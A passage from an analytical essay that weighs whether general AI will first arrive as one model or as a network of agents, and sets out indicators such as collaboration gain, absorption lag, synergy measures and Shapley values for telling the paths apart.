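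A network could have a long lead over general models in two ways. The last ability it needs could take general models years to absorb, or they could still lack an ability the network acquired long ago after everything else is in place. The contest results give little support for either, since general models caught up within about a year. But contests have clear scores, which make training easier. Abilities such as learning on the job may be harder to absorb, although it is also unclear which specialist would have them first.

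### Falling prices

If absorption takes about a year, specialists might still matter because they are cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test in January 2025 for 30 cents per question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents.

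Suppose a specialist costs a tenth as much as a general model for the same job. If the specialist's price stays the same and the general model's falls 13-fold a year, this 10-to-1 advantage would last about 11 months. A 100-to-1 advantage would last about 21 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at only 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the 10-to-1 advantage would last 12 to 17 months.

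Supporters of networks can reply that specialists get cheaper too, because better chips and training methods help small models as well as large ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If both prices fall 13-fold a year, a specialist that starts out ten times cheaper stays ten times cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues claim only that specialists may stay slightly cheaper, which is easier to defend.

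But the saving per task would shrink. If the general model costs 30 cents per task and the specialist costs 3, a company saves 27 cents each time it uses the specialist. If both prices fall by a factor of 13 each year, it saves about 2 cents per task after one year and less than a fifth of a cent after two. To keep saving as much in total, the company would have to run 13 times as many tasks each year as the year before. Otherwise, it may decide that finding, testing and supervising the specialist is no longer worth the effort.

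The cheap alternative may also be a general model. Luna cost less than o3 without being limited to science questions, and K2.5 is also general. Cheap models no longer have to be narrow to be good enough, which weakens the link between low cost and complementary skills.

Epoch AI's estimate is also limited to the cost of a fixed level of performance, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out. It doesn't measure the average price of AI, so the newest model can stay expensive while the performance of older models becomes almost free. Falling prices can also make networks larger. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future if they run on cheap models. Even that many agents could run on a handful of models.

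### When each new model becomes a component

The best reply to the absorption argument is that absorption is never complete, because each time a single model catches up with a system, developers can build a stronger system around the new model. OpenAI combined several general models for the 2025 programming contest. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* describes a method that brought open models to gold level by generating many programs, then grouping and ranking them, much as o1-ioi had. K2.5 scored higher when it worked with copies of itself than when it worked alone.

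The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, is a clear example. It had one neural network that suggested moves and a search procedure that used the network to look ahead. After each search, training adjusted the network to suggest the moves that the search had chosen. This made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. By the end of training, the network without search had a rating of 3,055, almost as high as the 3,144 of the complete AlphaGo system that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, the new system's rating was 5,185.

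So the network alone was nearly as strong as a complete system from two years earlier, and search still added more than 2,000 points. If general AI develops in the same way, the best system will always be ahead of the best single model and will cross any fixed threshold first. This is a strong argument that *L* will be positive.

How long the lead lasts depends on how much the system adds and how fast single models improve. If a system scores Δ points more than its best member, and the best single model gains *v* points a month, then

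> *L* ≈ Δ/*v*

On ARC-AGI-3, the best score in the standard setup rose from 30.2% in July 2026 to 81.2% in December, or about 10 points a month. At that rate, single models would need less than two months to gain the full 17.8 points that K2.5 gained by directing copies of itself, and about ten days to gain the 3.5 points left after allowing for better memory. These numbers come from different tests, so they only illustrate the calculation. At 1 point a month, single models would need about a year and a half to gain 17.8 points.

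A slowdown in model progress would therefore do the most to strengthen the case that general AI will first arrive as a network. Krier suggests that returns to scaling may diminish, which would leave more time to combine existing models before a better one arrived. Progress in 2026 shows little sign of slowing, though gains could become harder as models approach general ability.

A long lead also wouldn't be enough by itself for the patchwork hypothesis, which requires agents with complementary skills. AlphaGo Zero's search only gave one neural network more computation, and K2.5's subagents are copies of the model that directs them, so neither system combines agents with different skills.

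## What observations would tell the two paths apart

A system that outscores every individual model could be a network of different specialists, or it could be one model running many times, as when Kimi K2.5 directs copies of itself. To tell the two paths apart, an observer has to find out both how large the system's lead is and where it comes from.

### The gap at equal compute

The most direct indicator is how much more a group can do than the best single model with the same resources. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, define the collaboration gain as

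> Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

where Φ_M is the team's performance and Φ_S is the best that one agent can do with the same total budget. If a team scores 60 and one agent with equally many tokens scores 50, Γ is 1.2. The agent has to use its budget well, for example by making several attempts and keeping the best. On the single-model path, Γ should fall towards 1 on most kinds of task as models approach generality. On the network path, it should stay well above 1 in many fields.

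Results from 2026 depend heavily on the task. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens, and the single agents did at least as well on questions that require several linked steps. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found small gains for teams on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. With similar compute, debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than taking the most common of one model's answers, and merging several models' answers scored 2.7 points higher. Teams' advantage can be larger on long tasks. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) gave a team and a single agent the same model and $300 each to speed up a program on an AMD chip. The team made the program 2.13 times as fast, and the single agent made it 1.65 times as fast. On another task, the two were close after spending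 $200 each.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using 100 agents on twelve long tasks, such as formalising proofs and writing fast programs for graphics chips. All the agents ran on the same 27-billion-parameter model. Ten teams of ten, each with a shared forum and no manager, beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On one proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Teams had a higher average score than single agents, and running ten teams still gave ten chances at an unusually good result. With only ten agents in total, the advantage fell to 10%, so Γ depends on the size of the budget.

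These teams show how the gap can mislead. A group of copies can have a large gap, so the gap is evidence that groups beat single agents, but not that specialists beat copies. The baseline may also be out of date. The small model's teams beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks at the same price, but Sol was no longer OpenAI's strongest model. A gap also means little if the team spent more. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that teams beat single agents at reconstructing programs from their behaviour, but at three to seven times the cost.

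The clearest test of the open network was on Moltbook, where it scored very low. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam there while posing as ordinary agents. The discussions reached the right answer on 0.14% of them, mainly because 98.4% of the posts got no comments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 15.7% correctly. On the 35 questions that did get comments, the discussions were right 8.6% of the time and Claude 20%. The comparison didn't equalise compute, because the agents were free not to reply. It shows that this open network rarely used its members' abilities, but it doesn't rule out that a better-organised one could.

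### The trend in the absorption lag

Researchers could find the trend in the absorption lag by measuring it for many abilities, using a fixed score for each, and comparing abilities that systems gained in different years. A shrinking lag would be evidence for the single-model path, and a growing lag would be evidence for networks.

The lag between a network gaining an ability and a single model matching it will look short for recent abilities, even if the typical lag hasn't changed. If a network gained an ability in January 2026 and a single model had matched it by December, the lag is at most 11 months. If no single model has matched it yet, a simple average leaves that ability out. A fair estimate has to include these unmatched abilities.

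The cases described earlier give too few pairs of dates to estimate a trend. The newest open case is ARC-AGI-3, where the best standard score is still below GPT-6 Astra's score with an adapter. But that gap concerns one model's memory of its own work, so even a long lag there would not be evidence for the specialized-agent path.

### Base models and traffic between agents

An easier test is to count the distinct base models in the best systems. The single-model path and a swarm of copies both predict one base model, or a few interchangeable ones, while a patchwork needs several. The leading systems of 2026 had very few. One model found the Navier–Stokes proof and another formalised it, and K2.5's swarm has one. Samway and colleagues' cheapest strong team had two, both from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

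Counting the models in a team can overstate its variety. That team had one agent running Sol and 16 running the cheaper Luna. If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents that use model *i*, the effective number of models is 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², which is about 1.1 for this team. Different models can also start to behave alike. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had agents score the same items over five rounds, and in most settings the variance between their scores fell by at least half. The same trend appeared in 16 teams that mixed models.

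The count can also understate variety. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that copies of a mixture-of-experts model disagreed with one another more than copies of a smaller ordinary model did. This may be because different role prompts activated different experts, but the difference in size makes the cause uncertain.

Usage data would show whether people rely on networks in practice. An observer could measure the fraction of requests for which routing software chooses among several models, and the fraction of tasks that one owner's agent delegates to another's. The first fraction should be large if general AI arrives as a designed network, and the second if it arrives as an open one. But a router may only be choosing the cheapest model that is good enough, and agents with different owners may all run on the same model. The published figures for MCP and A2A count downloads, tool calls and supporting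 organisations, so they don't give either fraction.

### Replacing the specialists with copies

The most informative experiment, suggested earlier, is to replace a network's specialists with copies of one generalist and run the network again. A patchwork should lose ability in many fields, while a swarm or a generalist with helpers should lose almost none.

Nobody has run this comparison on a system close to general, but some smaller comparisons come close. Samway and colleagues' team of one Sol agent and 16 Luna agents scored 1.4 points less than a smaller team of only Sol agents, and cost 70% less. The all-Sol team was no less capable, so the mixture only saved money. *Dr. MAS* (2026) reports a similar result for search tasks. A team with one 7-billion-parameter model and two smaller ones performed almost as well as a team with the larger model in all three roles, and had a 41.8% lower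 API cost.

A mixture of models can also outperform copies of the best single model. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a mixture beat the same number of copies by up to 14.28 percentage points on a test of formal logic. Nielsen and colleagues' group of models likewise scored about 3 points lower when GPT-5 replaced every worker. Using different models produced real gains in both cases, but on a narrow range of tasks. A patchwork AGI would need such gains in nearly every field where its best member falls short.

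The experiment could wrongly suggest a patchwork if the generalist lacks access that the specialist had. For example, if a generalist replaces a hospital's agent but can't read the hospital's records, its failure doesn't measure its medical ability. The result also depends on which generalist is used, so the experimenter should try several before concluding that none can replace the specialists.

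### The signs of a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues point out that patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival, whereas a laboratory can run standard tests on a single model. They suggest three signs to look for.

One sign is that groups routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone. An observer would track the hardest tasks that the most capable groups can do. The proof task tested by Wang and colleagues shows that this sign doesn't distinguish specialists from copies, even at equal budgets. On Moltbook, the sign was absent even for easy work. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level mathematics problems there and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Other agents ignored 93 of the problems. They made only 12 attempts to solve the others, but 11 were correct, so they were able to combine the facts.

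Another sign is the rate at which new collaborations produce qualitatively new capabilities. For example, an observer could take 1,000 pairs of agents that first worked together in a given month and count how many pairs could then do a kind of task that neither agent could do before. In a patchwork, adding one specialist should make many such tasks possible, while adding another copy to a swarm should make few possible. A new model release could distort the rate, because agents that upgrade just as they start working together may gain the new ability from the upgrade. None of the studies above measures this rate.

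A final sign of a developing patchwork might be clusters of densely connected agents that persist over time, which Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores". To spot AGI early, they also recommend watching for sudden jumps in what the whole network can solve, especially if the network is also gathering resources and coordinating more. They warn that the clusters will be hard to track, because owners can delete, restart and copy agents, and agents can create proxies and sub-agents.

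Recent measurements show little of this structure. Moltbook's threads rarely went beyond one round of replies. In Samway and colleagues' all-Sol teams, 84% of messages went to the lead agent and only 4% passed between workers, so the graph was closer to a star than a dense cluster. Letting agents send messages during the work didn't improve the results, and it made teams of the weakest model perform worse. A dense cluster therefore doesn't prove new ability. It could also consist entirely of copies of one model, so an observer needs to know which models its members run on.

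Puelma Touzel proposes a way to detect roles before they form. In the model, the spread of agents' records in one kind of situation is proportional to 1/(1 − Λ), where Λ is the loop gain described earlier and roles form when it exceeds 1. The spread is twice its minimum when Λ is 0.5 and ten times its minimum when Λ is 0.9, so a platform's operator could compare the spread across situations to estimate which roles are likely to appear first. If every kind of situation has the same gain, all the roles appear at once, and someone who only counted existing roles would have no warning. But the model's agents could all be copies of one agent, so this method would detect a division of labour and not a combination of different abilities.

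### Measuring synergy

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses information theory to test whether a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts. The method divides the information that two sources carry about an outcome into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose the outcome is whether two coin flips match. Neither flip alone reveals anything about it, but together they determine it, so the information is all synergistic. If two agents both report the same flip, their information about that flip is all redundant.

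In the experiment, ten agents each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so it helps if some change their guesses more than others. One of Riedl's measures is

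> *S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

where *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and *I* is the information that one quantity carries about another. If *S* is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do when their information is added up.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. In a third of the groups, the agents got plain instructions. In another third, each agent was given a personality, and in the rest, the agents had personalities and were also told to think about what the others might do. *S* was positive on average in all three conditions. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance test, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. Success rates were about the same in all three conditions.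 Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, which fits the idea that a team needs a shared aim as well as different contributions.

Riedl's experiment covers one simple task and doesn't test whether a group can beat a single agent, which could easily find the target by repeatedly halving the range. The larger problem for telling the paths apart is that each group consisted of ten copies of one model. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that cloned parts can provide only redundant information unless something makes them differ. Personalities and random variation evidently made these copies differ enough, but gave no agent a new skill.

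Riedl and Rosas also describe synergy inside single language models, mostly in the middle layers. So synergy can occur in a single model, a swarm or a patchwork. The measured synergy also depends on what the researcher treats as a part and on the outcome and timescale studied. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more parts, so Riedl mostly measured pairs and groups of three. Synergy can help show that agents do more than work side by side, but it can't show that they have complementary abilities.

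### What each member contributes

A more direct approach is to work out which tasks each possible group of agents could do. *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (Bullard, 2025), a talk by DeepMind research scientist Kalesha Bullard, describes coalitional skill games, in which each player has some skills and each task requires some. A coalition of players can do a task if its members together have all the required skills, and the coalition's value is the total reward for the tasks it can do. Bullard uses the game to find good ways of dividing agents into teams, but it can also help to distinguish a patchwork from a generalist with helpers.

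Suppose a generalist G works with two specialists, L in law and S in statistics. The numbers that follow are invented. Tasks that need only writing are worth 30 points, those that need only law 10, and those that need only statistics 10. Tasks that need writing and law are worth 10, those that need writing and statistics 10, and those that need all three skills 30. G can only write in the patchwork but has all three skills in the other group.

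| Coalition | Value in the patchwork | Value if G has every skill |
|---|---|---|
| G | 30 | 100 |
| L | 10 | 10 |
| S | 10 | 10 |
| G and L | 50 | 100 |
| G and S | 50 | 100 |
| L and S | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

The Shapley value divides the total among the members by averaging what each one adds on joining, over every possible joining order. In the patchwork, L adds 10 when joining first, in two of the six orders. L adds 20 when joining after G alone, 10 when joining after S alone, and 50 when joining last, in the remaining two orders. The average is (10 + 10 + 20 + 10 + 50 + 50)/6, or 25. S also gets 25, and G gets 50. If G has every skill, G gets 90 and the others get 5 each.

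Both groups score 100, but credit is much more concentrated in the second. L and S still get 5 each there because they raise the score when added before G, even though G could do everything without them. Replacing both with copies of G would leave the second group's score at 100 but cut the patchwork's to 30.

Shapley values alone can mislead. Three copies of a model with every skill would get 33 points each, which looks like an even division of labour although any one of them could do all the work. The observer therefore also needs to know what each member can do alone. Real agents are harder to assess than these invented ones because their skills vary in strength and a badly organised group can score less than its best member. The number of groups to test also grows quickly, from seven with three agents to 1,023 with ten, so researchers would have to estimate the values from a sample of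 groups.

### The indicators and the four scenarios

The replacement experiment is the best way to tell a patchwork from a swarm. Ownership and traffic help distinguish a designed network from an open one. The table lists what to expect under each scenario around the time general AI arrives.

| Indicator | One generalist model | Swarm of copies | Designed network of specialists | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
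| Gap at equal compute | Small | Large on some long or divisible tasks | Large in many fields | Large in many fields, if agents respond to each other |
| Absorption lag | Shrinking | Short for skills, possibly longer for very large tasks | Long or growing | Long or growing |
| Distinct base models | One | One, or a few interchangeable ones | Several, all needed | Many, several of them needed |
| Usage | Routing mainly saves money | Mostly between copies | Much routing within one organisation | Much delegation between organisations |
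| Copies of one generalist replace the specialists | No specialists to replace | Little or no loss | Large loss in many fields | Large loss in many fields |
| Tasks solved by the group and no member | Few | Some, mainly long or divisible | Many, across fields | Many, across fields |
| New capabilities from new collaborations | Few | Few after the first copies | Many when a new specialist joins | Many as different owners' agents connect |
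| Stable dense clusters | Not needed | Possible, among copies | Different models under one owner | Different models across owners |
| Synergy | Possible inside the model | Possible between copies | Expected between specialists | Expected between specialists |
| Shapley values | Concentrated in one member | Equal, but each copy has the same skills | Spread over members with different skills | Spread over members with different skills and owners |
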